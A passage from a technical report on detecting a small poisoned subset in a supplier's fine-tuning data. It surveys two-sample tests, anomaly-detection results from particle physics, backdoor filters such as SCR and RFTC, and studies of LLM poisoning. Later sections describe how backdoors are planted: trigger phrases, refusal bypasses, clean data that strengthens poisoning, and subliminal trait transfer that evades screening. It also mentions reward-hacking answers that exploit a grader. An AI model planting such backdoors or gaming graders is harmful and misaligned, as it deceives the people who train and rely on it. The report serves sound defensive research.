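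*Classifying Anomalies THrough Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)* (2021) measured gains on about 120,000 collisions described by four features. With 0.6% signal, its best unlabelled method reached a gain of 14. Below 0.25%, no unlabelled method reached an excess of three standard errors, even with a perfect sample of the background as the reference. At 0.25%, the signal starts at 0.87 standard errors, so an excess of three means the gain had fallen to about 3.5. The training half then held about 150 signal events, close to the company's 125 altered pairs. With the same gain, the company's test would have about 40% power.

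The features still contained the information. In *Back to the Roots*, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the same four features with true labels, and it reached a gain of about 17. They also compared neural networks with boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. With 0.6% signal, the trees reached a gain of 15 and the network slightly less. Adding five features of pure noise cut the network's gain to below 4, while the trees still did better than chance with 50 noise features. When a company compares 768-number embeddings, most of the numbers may be noise of this kind.

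Finke and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset and found that the gain depended mainly on the number of signal events divided by the square root of the number of background events. If the same holds for text, a classifier can learn from an altered fraction half as large when the dataset is four times as large.

In *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection*, Das, Hein and colleagues (2026) show how far the limit can fall with better features and training. They trained ensembles of 50 boosted-tree models to find six kinds of signal among 120,000 collisions. The table converts their results into the average share of signal needed for an excess of five standard errors, the usual threshold for a discovery in physics.

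| Features | Perfect reference | Reference from neighbouring data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard features | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| 56 features of one type | 0.14% | 0.23% |
| 980 features of another type | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Both types together | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| Random selection of 22 for each model | 0.12% | 0.17% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Das and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best cut-off, but five standard errors is much stricter than a 5% false alarm rate, and 0.12% is less than half the company's altered fraction. The extra features helped because physicists had designed them to describe the relevant structure. Cai, Bhargava and Nachman (2025), in *Optimal Transport Event Representation for Anomaly Detection*, found a similar advantage with 0.5% signal, where adding designed features nearly doubled the gain and deep learning on the raw measurements was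 less effective. The company may do better with counts of phrases, code patterns and formatting than with embeddings alone.

### Harmless differences, stopping rules and false confidence

Differences unrelated to the alteration can reduce the classifier's loss far more than the altered subset does. A rise in coding questions from 20% to 21% can reduce the total loss by about 8 on the scale of the earlier table, about 60 times as much as the overlapping subset in its first row. If a change in formatting lets the classifier identify the source of 60% of examples, the reduction is about 2,000. The classifier then learns formatting first and may have little capacity or training time left for the altered pairs.

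Differences in formatting inflate σ even if the estimator also learns the altered pairs. Suppose half of the ordinary examples receive a probability of 0.4 and half receive 0.6, depending on their format, so that σ is 0.1. If altered examples score 0.35 higher on average, the efficacy is only 0.35 / 0.1 = 3.5.

The CATHODE experiments tested this problem with CWoLa hunting, which takes its reference from collisions at neighbouring masses. The researchers changed two features so that they varied with mass. The classifier could then tell the datasets apart without any signal, and it completely lost its ability to find the signal. *SIGMA* (2024) reports a milder version, in which errors in a simulated reference overwhelmed weak signals. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) explains that such differences usually dominate the loss because anomalies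 are so rare.

Harmless differences can also make a detector look better than it is. For one kind of signal, Das and colleagues found a gain above 1 even when the training data contained no signal, because chance differences between the datasets happened to point towards it. A planted-contamination trial could mislead a team in the same way unless it includes classifiers trained without planted examples.

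Amram and colleagues note that heavy regularisation may leave a model unable to represent sharp, local differences. Early stopping depends on validation loss. A validation set of 10,000 examples, half from each dataset, would contain only about 12 altered pairs, and having a few of them fall outside the set could determine whether training continues.

Miscalibration weakens the test when it is uneven. Multiplying every score by the same constant has no effect, because it scales Δ and σ equally. But suppose the company averages the logarithms of the estimated density ratios, and the classifier wrongly gives 1% of ordinary examples a log ratio of 5. In the one-dimensional example, σ rises from about 0.03 to 0.5, while altered examples still average about 2.7. The efficacy falls to about 5.4, too low for 80% power. The company could easily overlook this error, because it affects ordinary examples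 in both datasets equally and so raises no false alarms.

### Why a low average error is not enough

An estimated density ratio can be accurate on average and still be useless for finding the altered subset. In the one-dimensional example, an estimate of 1 everywhere has an average absolute error of only 0.005 over the reference, but the true ratio at a score of 4 is about 16. This large error barely affects the average because only about 23 of 100,000 reference examples score above 3.5.

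An estimate that captures the bump but has random errors of about 0.1 for every example has an average error 20 times as large as the constant estimate's. Its logistic loss is also worse, because the random errors add more than twice as much loss as missing the bump does. Yet averaging the logarithms of its ratios would reveal the subset at about seven standard errors. A team that selects the model with the lowest error or loss would choose the constant estimate, which would never reveal the subset.

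In their paper on automated tests, Kübler and colleagues proved that the exact minimiser of squared error also has the highest power, but this result does not rank the imperfect models a team has to choose between. The witness test avoids this problem by training its score to maximise an estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio directly, with cross-validation to limit overfitting. This estimate is also noisy when only 125 altered examples are available for training, so planted-contamination trials remain the more reliable way to compare models.

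### Larger references and cross-fitting

A larger reference helps both training and testing because it makes clearer which regions ordinary examples rarely reach. In the CATHODE experiments, raising the number of reference events used for training from 60,000 to 200,000 significantly improved the gain, but 800,000 brought no further improvement because the limit by then was the amount of signal, which a larger reference does not increase.

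The extra events came from a generative model, but this approach is riskier for text. If the company enlarged its reference with model-written answers, the classifier would probably learn the model's style. Adding older trusted data has a similar drawback because it adds more harmless drift.

Cross-fitting scores each fifth of the data with a classifier trained on the other four fifths. Each classifier is then trained on about 200 altered pairs instead of 125, and all 100,000 examples per dataset are used in the test. By the formula, this lowers the required efficacy from 6.3 to 4.5.

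In *Extending the Bump Hunt*, a form of cross-fitting raised the excess from 1.8 to seven standard errors in a simulated search with 522 signal events among 81,341 background events. The paper argued that testing on separate parts of the data prevents a classifier from exploiting the fluctuations it learned. However, Amram and colleagues cite later work showing that cross-fitting can still amplify chance fluctuations, because every part is used for both training and testing. The company should therefore set its threshold by shuffling the dataset labels and repeating the whole procedure, including training. With 199 shuffles and five parts, that means training 995 extra classifiers.

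### Ensembles

Averaging several models reduces σ where their errors differ. Models trained on different parts of the data tend to overfit different examples but agree where there is a consistent excess. Finke and colleagues found that averaging was important for boosted trees with many noise features, but helped neural networks much less. Das and colleagues gave each model in the average a random selection of 22 features, which cut training time about 50-fold with little loss of sensitivity.

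An ensemble cannot recover information that all its models miss. If only one model in 20 detects the altered pairs, averaging divides its contribution by 20. Using only the best model preserves the signal, but with more models to choose from, one is more likely to score well by chance, so the model has to be chosen on data that is not used in the final test.

Disagreement between classifiers suggests that they have not learned a stable difference between the datasets. *The Interplay of Machine Learning–based Resonant Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) compared several ways of building the reference. Below about 750 injected signal events, each method's performance varied greatly from one retraining to the next, and the methods disagreed about which events were most suspicious. Such disagreement does not reveal whether the altered subset is absent or just too small to learn.

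Using models with different settings helps detect more kinds of change. Amram and colleagues report that combining several kernel widths makes sensitivity more even across signals. But no test can have power against every possible change, and adding too many tests lowers power because each one needs a stricter threshold.

### Tests within regions

Testing each topic separately can raise the altered fraction. Suppose the company has 20 topics of equal size and all 250 altered pairs belong to one of them. That topic has 2,500 held-out examples per dataset, and 5% of its candidate examples are altered. Even with the false alarm rate divided by 20, the test needs an efficacy of only 2.1 for 80% power, compared with 6.3 for the whole dataset. A change in the mix of topics also no longer affects the result.

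If the altered pairs are spread evenly over the topics, they still make up 0.25% of each topic, but each test has far fewer examples. Detecting them in any given topic with 80% power would then require an efficacy of about 41. A separate classifier for each topic would also have only about six altered pairs to learn from. The company can reduce this problem by training one classifier on all topics and testing its scores both within topics and overall.

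Physicists use the same idea when they search for a new particle in a narrow range of masses, where they have a theoretical reason to expect the signal to be concentrated. But an attacker who knows how the company divides its data can spread the altered pairs across every region.

### Prior knowledge of the alteration

A classifier with fewer parameters to fit needs fewer examples. In *Incorporating Physical Priors into Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Cheng, Singh and Nachman (2024) first trained classifiers on simulated signals covering a grid of particle masses and two kinds of decay. When comparing the real datasets, they froze the networks and adjusted only the signal fraction and three physical parameters. Fitting these four numbers leaves far less room to fit noise than fitting every weight in a network.

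Cheng and colleagues' method found signals more than ten times weaker than an ordinary domain classifier could, and for signal fractions of 0.1% or more it matched a classifier trained on the true labels. Adding ten noise features made the ordinary classifier about ten times less sensitive but did not affect the new method. At a signal fraction of 0.03%, even the classifier trained on true labels would raise the excess to only about two standard errors, so they conclude that no method could be useful below that. Most of the gap between the ordinary classifier and this limit therefore came from estimator error.

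The method did not extrapolate well to masses outside the grid, although Cheng and colleagues caution that those signals also differed in other ways. The company could train a similar detector on many simulated kinds of insecure code, but would have little reason to expect it to find swapped refund answers.

Using prior knowledge only to build the representation is less restrictive. In *Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection*, Li, Nachman and Noll (2026) trained a compact representation on simulated background and many hypothetical signals, then ran an ordinary comparison in that representation. This substantially improved sensitivity, even to some signals missing from the training set. *OmniLearned* (2025) reports a similar benefit from general pre-training on particle jets. Models trained from scratch showed only marginal sensitivity to a signal that the pre-trained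 models detected above the discovery threshold.

### Known contaminants in flow cytometry

A team with examples of the contaminant can estimate the ideal test's score directly. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* does this for flow cytometry, which measures chemical markers on individual cells. A laboratory may already have labelled examples of a rare cell type and want to know whether a blood sample contains it.

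The method divides the space of measurements into bins, estimates r(x)/p(x) − 1 in each bin from the labelled examples, and averages these values over the new sample. The choice of bins is crucial because the evidence for a small contamination lies where ordinary cells are extremely rare. The method therefore chooses splits that maximise the estimated χ² divergence. An ordinary classification tree splits closer in, where the majority cell type changes. In a simulation with two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, the χ² splits moved outwards as the training data grew from 10,000 to a million examples, while the ordinary tree's boundaries barely changed.

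More data then lowered the smallest detectable fraction faster than it did in a kernel test. With ten times as much data, that fraction fell about ninefold when the clusters were 5.7 standard deviations apart and about 4.5-fold when they were 1.4 standard deviations apart. In the kernel test it fell only about threefold, although that test had more power when samples were small and the clusters were close together.

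On real blood data, the researchers treated one cell type at a time as the contaminant and tested samples of 10,000 cells. The rarest type made up 1% of cells on average, and the method detected it more than 75% of the time with a false alarm rate of about 4%. The kernel test had low power, but it had no labelled examples to learn from. The task was about as hard as the company's in terms of ε√n, which was 1.0 here and 0.79 for the company's full dataset.

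According to the paper's error bounds, adding contaminant examples hardly improves the detection rate once every important bin contains enough of them. The size of the reference can matter for much longer, because the method spreads the reference over all the bins. With 20 bins, the bounds suggest that the reference limits sensitivity until it is roughly 20 times as large as the candidate. A company with a few hundred examples of a known attack may therefore benefit more from collecting trusted data than from collecting more examples of the attack.

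The company should still run a general comparison alongside a detector built from known attacks, because that detector can miss a new attack. According to the signal-to-noise formula, allowing each test a 2.5% false alarm rate raises its smallest detectable fraction by only about 13%.

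## Finding the individual altered examples

After an alarm, the company knows that the candidate dataset differs from the reference, but not which examples to remove. Finding them is harder than detecting the shift, because many slightly unusual examples can add up to a clear difference even when none of them stands out.

### Ranking by density ratio

The company can sort the candidate examples by estimated density ratio, or by a domain classifier's score, which gives the same order. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows that this requires no known examples of the alteration, because q(x)/p(x) rises with r(x)/p(x), the best possible score, whatever the altered fraction. Classification without labels works in particle physics for the same reason.

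Many outlier detectors instead rank examples by how rare they are in the reference. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this ranking is best only if altered examples are spread evenly over everything the reference distribution can produce. Suppose the 250 altered answers are near-copies of one common answer. An outlier detector would miss them because none is rare in the reference, but their density ratio would be high because the candidate contains far more of them than the reference does. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) describes a score that inverts the ratio, so values near 0 mark the most suspicious examples.

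The accuracy of the order depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a classifier's errors in separating the two datasets can grow by a factor of 1/ε when it has to separate altered from ordinary examples. For the company, this factor is 400. If a classifier flags 0.05 percentage points fewer candidate examples than the best classifier with the same false positive rate, it flags only 50 fewer examples, but those could all be altered, which would be a fifth of all the altered examples.

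### Precision when altered examples are rare

Suppose a scorer catches 90% of altered examples and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 225 of the company's 250 altered pairs and about 998 of the 99,750 ordinary ones. Its precision, the share of suspects that really are altered, is 225/1,223, or about 18%. In general,

precision = ε·c / (ε·c + (1 − ε)·f)

where c is the share of altered examples caught and f is the share of ordinary examples wrongly flagged. To reach 50% precision with the same catch rate, the scorer could wrongly flag only 0.23% of ordinary examples. For 90% precision the limit is 0.025%, or 25 examples.

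Even the exact density ratio may not achieve this. For an example to be more likely altered than unaltered, its ratio must be above about 2, which means it must be about 400 times as likely under R as under P. The table shows how many candidate examples would pass that threshold if ordinary scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Altered scores | Altered examples past even odds | Ordinary examples past even odds |
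|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, standard deviation 0.5 | 217 | 29 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the ideal test would detect the altered subset more than 95% of the time, but the company could identify only about six of the 250 altered pairs with better than even odds.

### Choosing where to cut the list

The company doesn't know the precision of its list, but it can estimate it from reference examples that it knows are ordinary. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, do this with a method called AdaDetect. With the company's data, it could work as follows:

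1. Split the reference into 50,000 training examples and 50,000 held-back examples.
2. Train a domain classifier to tell the training examples from a mixture of the held-back examples and the whole candidate.
3. Score every example in the mixture.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off at which the estimated share of false suspects is at most 10%.

If H held-back examples and C candidate examples score above the cut-off, the estimated share of false suspects is

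(100,000/50,001)·(1 + H)/C

For each held-back example above the cut-off, about two ordinary candidate examples should also be above it, because the candidate is twice as large. The classifier can't treat ordinary candidate examples differently from held-back ones, since both have the same label in training. Marandon and colleagues prove that the average share of false suspects therefore stays at or below 10% however bad the classifier is, though a bad one produces a short or empty list.

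With a perfect score and altered scores near 4, the cut-off would be about 3.55. The list would have about 223 suspects, 19 of them ordinary. Under the formula, any list must have at least 20 suspects, because the estimate can't fall to 10% with fewer. To identify a single altered example at this level, the company would need to hold back about a million reference examples.

The guarantee assumes that the ordinary candidate examples come from the same distribution as the reference. If the supplier has started covering a new product, questions about that product count as correct discoveries, although the company would consider them false suspects.

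### Estimating the altered fraction

An estimate of ε would show how long the list should be and how many altered examples it misses. Statisticians call this mixture proportion estimation. The two datasets alone don't determine the answer. Suppose R′ is an even blend of R and P. Then

(1 − ε)P + εR = (1 − 2ε)P + 2εR′

The company's candidate could therefore contain 250 distinctive altered pairs, or 500 altered pairs of which half look exactly like ordinary ones. No amount of data can distinguish these cases. The data can rule out small values of ε but not large ones, so the confidence interval that Blanchard and colleagues derive for ε is one-sided.

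The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines as R not being a mixture that contains P. The true ε is then the smallest value that fits the data, and 1 − ε is the lowest value the density ratio approaches. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives a weaker sufficient condition and a way to correct existing estimators when irreducibility fails. The company can't check either condition from the data, so it should treat an estimate of ε as a minimum.

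Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, estimate the unaltered fraction of the candidate dataset, 1 − ε, from a region with almost no altered examples. They sort held-out examples by a classifier's score and take the end that looks most like the reference. They then divide the fraction of candidate examples that fall in that region by the same fraction for the reference. A larger region makes the estimate less noisy but may let in altered examples, so they choose the cut-off that minimises an upper confidence bound on the estimate.

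With altered scores near 4 and 50,000 held-out examples per dataset, the region below 3 would give an estimate of about 0.24%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. The error is this small because the region holds nearly all the ordinary examples. If altered scores have a mean of 1 and the same spread as ordinary ones, the company would have to use a region of much lower scores to avoid them. For the region below −1, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, six times the altered fraction. The general error bound that Garg and colleagues prove is looser still, at about two percentage points with 95% confidence, even if its unspecified constant is set to 1.

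### SCR: a shared shift within a class

Two recent defences against backdoors go beyond scoring each example separately and look for a pattern that several suspicious examples share. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, developed one for labelled images. Its full name is semantic counterfactual residualization, and it requires a few clean images of each class:

1. Train an image classifier on the suspect dataset, and represent each image by the activations of one of its layers.
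2. Approximate each image's representation by a weighted average of clean images from the same class, choosing the weights separately for each image. Subtract this average, which leaves a residual.
3. Within each class, model the residuals as two groups, one centred on zero and one shifted by an unknown vector u. Expectation-maximisation estimates u by alternating between two calculations: how likely each residual is to belong to the shifted group, and which u and group size best fit those probabilities.
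4. Flag any class whose shift is much larger than the median across classes, by more than ten times the typical deviation.
5. In flagged classes, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u. Remove images that score above a threshold set from the clean images, with a nominal 1% error rate.

The method approximates each clean image using only the other clean images, so that the threshold is set fairly. Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks with 30 clean images per class. They included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defense. The table shows averages over the attacks, each of which was run ten times.

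| Dataset | Attacks | Images poisoned | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 1% to 5% | 99.71% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 0.1% to 5% | 99.87% | 0.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 0.2% to 5% | 99.81% | 0.23% |

One test on Tiny ImageNet has the same numbers as the company's case, with 250 poisoned images among 100,000. The attack, BAAT, uses a meaningful attribute of the picture as its trigger and leaves the labels correct. SCR caught all 250 poisoned images and flagged 0.27% of the clean ones, or about 269, for a precision of 48%. The competing detector with the best average on this dataset caught none. However, all the poisoned images were in a single class of 500 images, so half of that class was altered. The company's altered pairs may not be concentrated in this way.

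Step 4, which compares classes, is essential. When Yang and colleagues skipped it, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. Any class has some chance pattern in its residuals, and the method fits u to that pattern, so ordinary images score higher than the independent clean ones. With step 4, SCR flagged nothing in the three original, unpoisoned datasets. But the step assumes that the attack targets one class. An alteration spread evenly across classes would raise the median too, so no class would stand out.

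SCR also requires training a classifier on the suspect data first. The company could use a small model for this, but it would need labels, such as topics, in place of image classes.

### RFTC: repeated wording in unexpected answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, designed a method for text, which they call RFTC (reference filtration and TF-IDF clustering). The reference here is a trusted model instead of a dataset:

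1. Have the reference model answer every prompt. It can be much smaller than the model the team wants to train.
2. Split each answer in the dataset into sentences, and find what share of each sentence's two-word runs also occurs in the reference model's answer. If any sentence scores below 10%, the example is suspicious.
3. Represent each suspicious answer by TF-IDF, which counts words but gives more weight to those that few answers contain. Group the answers into at most ten clusters.
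4. Return the most scattered cluster to the dataset as clean, and remove the rest.

The tests of RFTC used two sets of translations between Chinese and English and one set of questions and answers, with 1%, 2% or 5% of examples poisoned. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections or a particular sentence structure. In the main tests, RFTC caught 96% to nearly 100% of poisoned examples and removed almost no clean ones. The attacks worked 80% to 99% of the time on models trained without a defence, and never worked after RFTC filtered the data.

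Neither stage of RFTC was enough by itself. In samples of 10,000 translations, the filter caught all the poisoned examples but also flagged about 15% of the clean ones. Clustering without the filter removed 23% to 44% of clean examples when 1% of the sample was poisoned, but none at 2% or 5%. The filter helps by raising the poisoned fraction before clustering. With both stages, RFTC caught only 65% of the rare-word examples when 1% of the sample was poisoned.

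Chen and colleagues did not test fractions as low as the company's. If the filter performed equally well on the company's data, it would select all 250 altered pairs and about 15,000 ordinary ones, so 1.6% of the selected pairs would be altered. That is between the fractions at which clustering failed and succeeded. The filter would probably do worse, because two good answers to an open-ended question may share few two-word sequences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging open-ended answers remains difficult.

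RFTC is also unsuitable for detecting whether a dataset has been altered, since it keeps only one cluster of suspicious answers even when no examples are poisoned. On the three unpoisoned datasets, it removed 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the data. The company should use it only after another test has found a difference.

### Scattered or ordinary-looking alterations

Both methods depend on altered examples resembling one another. SCR needs their residuals to point in a common direction. When Yang and colleagues scored images by the size of the residual instead of its direction, the catch rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and to 16% and 25% on the other datasets. RFTC relies on poisoned answers forming what Chen and colleagues describe as compact clusters among dispersed clean answers. A search for sentences new to the candidate might also find the fixed sentences their attacks added, such as "But I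 may be lying to you".

If the company's altered answers recommend an unsafe dose in 250 different ways, RFTC may find no compact cluster and return them all to the dataset as clean. A method like SCR would do better if unsafe advice shifted the answers in a common direction in its representation. But if 250 residuals of equal length point in random directions, their average is only about a sixteenth as long as each one, so they have almost no shared shift.

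Sometimes none of the altered examples is odd on its own. If coding questions rise from 20% to 21% of the candidate dataset, 1,250 of its 21,000 coding questions are surplus. Each coding question then has a 6% chance of being surplus, and no ranking can improve on that. The company should instead look for the cause in the supplier's process, and it can restore the old mix by removing 1,250 coding questions at random. Data can also carry a harmful trait even though every example looks innocuous, so a reader may see nothing wrong in a list of suspected examples.

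### When human review makes low precision acceptable

A precision of 18% is too low to justify accusing a supplier of tampering with any particular example, but it can be high enough for choosing which examples to read. At two minutes each, reading all 1,223 suspect examples would take about 41 hours, while reading the whole candidate dataset would take more than 3,300. The suspect list contains 225 altered pairs, and a random sample of the same size would contain only about three.

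The company may not have to read the whole list. If 18% of the suspects are altered and they are spread randomly through the list, the first 20 suspects include at least one altered pair 98% of the time. A good ranking would put more of them near the top. Once a reviewer has found a trigger phrase or a recurring flaw, the company can search the dataset for it, and may also find some of the 25 altered pairs that the scorer missed. Reviewers can also dismiss many false suspects together, for example if they all concern a new product.

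Reviewing the list only works if reviewers can recognise an altered example. If they missed 86% of altered pairs, as professional annotators did with subtly poisoned images, they would find only about 31 of the 225. Reviewers need to know security to spot insecure code, and they need to look up doses to spot a wrong one. The company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing known altered examples into the list.

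If data is plentiful, the company could instead delete every suspect unread, which would remove only 1% of its ordinary pairs. When Yang and colleagues deleted the images SCR had flagged and retrained, the attacks worked less than 1% of the time on average, compared with 60% to 94% after they deleted the same number of images from each class at random. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of training on clean data. But false suspects tend to be similar to one another, so deleting them can remove most of a small group. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the attacked class was 86.3% after SCR, compared with 89.9% when only the poisoned images were removed. Before deleting suspects unread, the company should therefore check whether they include most of the examples on any topic or in any language.

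## Whether a detected difference will change the trained model

An alarm from a two-sample test doesn't show how training on the candidate would change the company's assistant. A rise in coding questions from 20% to 21% of the data is easy to detect but probably wouldn't change the assistant's behavior much. A trigger phrase in 250 pairs barely changes most statistics but can be enough to plant a backdoor.

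### The number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that, to poison a model, an attacker must control a fixed percentage of its pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

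The poisoning attack tested by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

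The damage stayed the same as the datasets grew, but the statistical evidence would not. When altered and ordinary examples overlap, the evidence is proportional to ε√n. If the number of altered documents is fixed at k, then ε = k/n, and

ε√n = k/√n

For the company's 250 pairs among 100,000, this value is 0.79. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. For 250 poisoned documents among these, the value is 0.02, so they provide about a fortieth of the evidence.

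A trigger phrase that never occurs in ordinary text avoids this problem, because it is equally easy to detect at any dataset size. But suppose one ordinary document in 10,000 contains the phrase. The company would expect it about ten times in each of its datasets, so 250 extra occurrences would be obvious. In 155 million documents, the company would expect it about 15,500 times, and the extra 250 would be only 1.4 standard errors.

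Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the company's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

250 is not a general threshold, because these were simple backdoors. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Other attacks need a larger share of the data. In one earlier study, poisoning less than about 5% of a preference dataset, which records which of two answers people prefer, failed to create a backdoor that worked on all requests.

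### Poisoned data that needs clean data

Clean data can also strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

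Extra training time does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time. The table shows the effect in four settings.

| Behaviour after training | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers Michael in German | 0% (5,000 examples) | 72.0% (100,000 clean examples added) |
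| Answers Michael like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% (600 examples) | 71.9% (20,000 added) |
| Gives misaligned answers when told that only passing the grading script matters | 6.7% (970 examples) | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |
| Classifies other digits as 7 if they have a white patch | 9.8% (500 examples) | 60.5% (9,000 added) |

In the second row, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names. In the third, they were answers that exploited a grading criterion. The untrained model's rate in that row was 4.3%. In the fourth, they were images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a patch in the corner and labeled 7.

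Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always occurs together with the trigger (the name Michael), so training can link the trait to either one. It mostly links the trait to the task, which takes a smaller change to the model. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in an ordinary conversation is

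L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constant a measures training's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and c measures its resistance to linking the trait to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3% of the trait, and adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises this to 76%.

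The same constants give 14% for the company's 250 altered pairs among 99,750 clean ones, if the altered and clean pairs match closely. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor when there were about 500 poisoned lists, twice the number of altered pairs in the company's data.

The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 6.7% with poisoned data alone, 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions, and 15.7% when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data.

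These results make it risky to judge a suspicious subset separately. If the company trains a small model on only the suspicious pairs, the model might behave normally, even though the same pairs would create a backdoor as part of the whole candidate. A new supplier's data could also look harmless until the company combines it with its older, trusted data, which then provides the contrast. It therefore makes sense to exclude unchanged rows from a statistical comparison, but a trial training run should include them.

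The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, but they have not tested this.

Adding clean data does not always help an attacker. In earlier work on traits hidden in a teacher model's answers, the effect nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean data lowered the attack's success rate once training batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With batches of 32, the company's data would have one altered pair in about every 12 batches. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, so it is unclear how common this drop is in larger ones.

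### Traits in data that never mentions them

The German lists are an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's outputs that have no visible connection to it. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* gives the standard example, in which a teacher that likes owls passes on this preference through lists of numbers.

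A difference in training data can have a large effect on the trained model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples designed to create a preference for Ronald Reagan. People and language models had screened the examples to remove anything that appeared related to him. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the model named Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%.

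A keyword search would find nothing in such data, and neither would most readers, but a statistical comparison might. If two datasets of equal size had the same joint distribution of prompts and answers, training on either would produce the same behaviour apart from chance. Any systematic effect on the model therefore requires a difference between the distributions, although the representation may not capture that difference, or it may be too small to detect.

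It makes sense to look at the activations of the model that the company plans to train. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that, in two open models, the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations. During fine-tuning, the student learns a vector in a similar direction. Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model, so an embedding from an unrelated model might not capture the patterns that would affect the company's model.

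A teacher's traits don't always pass to its students. The AI company CTGT tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model whose measured censorship was 45 points higher on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched controls. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that American models trained on DeepSeek's outputs became better at financial reasoning but no more censored than before. A domain classifier could probably have distinguished DeepSeek's answers from another source's, so this may be a large statistical difference that had no effect on censorship. The students had a different base model from the teacher, which may have helped prevent the censorship from transferring.

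Measuring such effects requires a control, because almost any fine-tuning changes how a model answers open-ended questions. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that researchers can mistake this general drift for trait transfer, and that reporting only the traits that did transfer is misleading.

### Predicting a change from activations

Several methods use the untrained model to estimate what a dataset would teach it. One comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattering the user. To find it, the researchers subtract the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. They then compute a projection difference for the training data:

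ΔP = average over examples of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]·v

Here y is the training answer to prompt x, y′ is the untrained model's own answer to the same prompt, a is the average activation over an answer, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. A positive value suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The method uses the model's own answers as the reference, so it doesn't need a trusted dataset, but generating an answer to every prompt takes a lot of computation.

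The company could compute this score for every example in both datasets and compare the averages. If 0.25% of the examples were altered, they would have to score about 4.5 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones for the comparison to have 80% power, according to the signal-to-noise formula for learned scores. The company would also have to choose the trait in advance, so the score could miss a side effect that nobody had thought of.

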